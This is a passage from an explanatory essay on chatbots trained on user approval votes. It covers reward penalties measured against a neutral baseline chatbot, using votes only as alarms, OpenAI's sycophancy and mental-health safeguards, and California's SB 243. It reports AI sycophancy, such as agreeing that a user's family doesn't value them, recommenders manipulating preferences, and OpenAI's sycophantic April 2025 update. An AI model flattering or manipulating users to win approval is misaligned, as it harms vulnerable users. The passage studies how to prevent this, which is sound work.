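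Raising the penalty would take marks from "That's really painful" for recognising the user's pain, but might take none from "It does sound as though your family doesn't value you" in a mild tone. In a small pilot study, *Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026), five people spent five minutes talking to each of two versions of a robot. One version responded only to the person's words, while the other also received estimates of the person's emotions and the robot's own. The second version's tone followed the speaker's more closely, and after a negative remark, the sentiment of the speaker's next words improved more. Five people are too few to establish much, and speakers who have just said something very negative usually say something less negative next. But the result suggests that following a user's mood can go along with relief, which is a reason not to treat similarity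 itself as the harm.

### Penalising changes that a neutral chatbot would not cause

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, whose simulation of drifting preferences is described in the theory section, also proposed a remedy that doesn't require judging individual replies. A developer uses past data to train a model of how people's preferences change in response to what they see, then uses the model to predict how a new recommender would change them. The reward includes a penalty for the difference between the predicted changes and changes that count as safe, such as those that would have happened without the system's interference. In their simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulating users and still earned engagement.

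For a chatbot, the reward might be

approval − ν × |mood with this chatbot − mood with a neutral chatbot|

where ν sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user arrives at −3 on the scale of affect and would be at −1.5 after talking with a neutral chatbot. If a chatbot that dwells on the insult leaves her at −2.5, the difference is 1 point. If an unusually skilful one leaves her at −0.5, the difference is also 1 point, and it receives the same penalty for having helped. A developer could penalise only changes for the worse, but would then have to decide which changes are worse. Anger at an abusive partner may be an improvement on resignation.

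The choice of a neutral chatbot is just as debatable. It might say nothing, be trained without user signals, or behave like a cautious counsellor, and each would set a different baseline for normal change. Nobody can observe the same person having the same conversation twice, so the comparison always relies on a prediction. Randomly assigning users to the two chatbots gives a reliable average difference but doesn't show which individuals got worse. Williams and colleagues doubt that any of the proposed methods, including this one, prevents harm without unrealistic assumptions.

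The approach seems most useful for slow changes that can't be seen in any single reply, such as growing dependence or an increasingly harsh view of one's family. A company could measure these changes in a random sample of consenting users before trying to include them in a reward.

### Using votes only as an alarm

A developer could keep user signals out of training and use them only to find faults. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, and a cluster of them after an update is worth investigating. So is an unexpected rise in thumbs-up for emotional conversations. Anthropic did this kind of audit when it studied votes on Claude conversations to find where approval and users' interests diverge.

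Han and colleagues propose using Meta's heart predictor before release, alongside other checks, to block any version that would make users less satisfied.

Using approval rates to reject the worst version of a system has a much weaker effect than using them to choose the best. Suppose a company has ten candidate versions whose approval rates follow a bell curve. If it releases the most popular one, approval will average 1.54 standard deviations above the candidates' mean. If it rejects only the least popular one and chooses among the other nine on different grounds, approval will average 0.17 standard deviations above the mean. The second rule therefore favors any trait users like, including endorsement, about one-ninth as strongly.

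The drawback is that the chatbot learns less from its users. Paid raters can miss problems that votes can reveal, for example that people find a chatbot's standard expression of sympathy insulting. The company also has to act on an alarm, and OpenAI did not act on its expert testers' doubts in April 2025. If a company overrides its alarms because a version is popular, votes are again deciding what it releases.

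### What developers do now

OpenAI has responded mainly by adding tests before release. In May 2025, it said it was adding sycophancy checks to its release process and would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

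Later changes focused on people in distress. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, gave over 25% fewer undesirable replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The company acknowledged that it still needed stronger safeguards in long conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering, and that parental controls would follow.

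In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that this reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The *Addendum to GPT-5 system card sensitive conversations* gives test scores for the August and October versions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose from about 0.51 to 0.98 for handling emotional reliance, from 0.27 to 0.93 for mental health, and from 0.87 to 0.93 for messages about an intention to self-harm.

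These are large improvements, but they are on new tests that OpenAI designed itself, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average use. The tests also measure what the model wrote, not how users felt afterwards. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Their review gives some independent support for the improvement, though their smaller figure is for a different pair of models and can't be compared directly with the test scores.

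OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes a further measure, "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. In the company's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is reassuring for OpenAI, because the safeguard did not lower user approval. But it also means that training on user votes would never have led the model to use such a safeguard, and that nobody could tell from the votes if it were missing.

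OpenAI also publishes a set of principles for its models, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Testers can check a model against written principles, but publishing them doesn't ensure that models follow them. The version in force in April 2025 already discouraged sycophancy, yet OpenAI still released that month's sycophantic update.

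### Legal limits on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what companion chatbots do during a conversation, not the signals that companies train them on. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. A similar law in New York requires reminders for users of any age.

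An earlier draft of California's SB 243 came closer to regulating the training reward. It would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards for users and other features that encourage more chatbot use, but legislators removed this provision before passing the bill. The law still allows a company to train a companion chatbot to prolong sessions, as long as it interrupts children's sessions every three hours.
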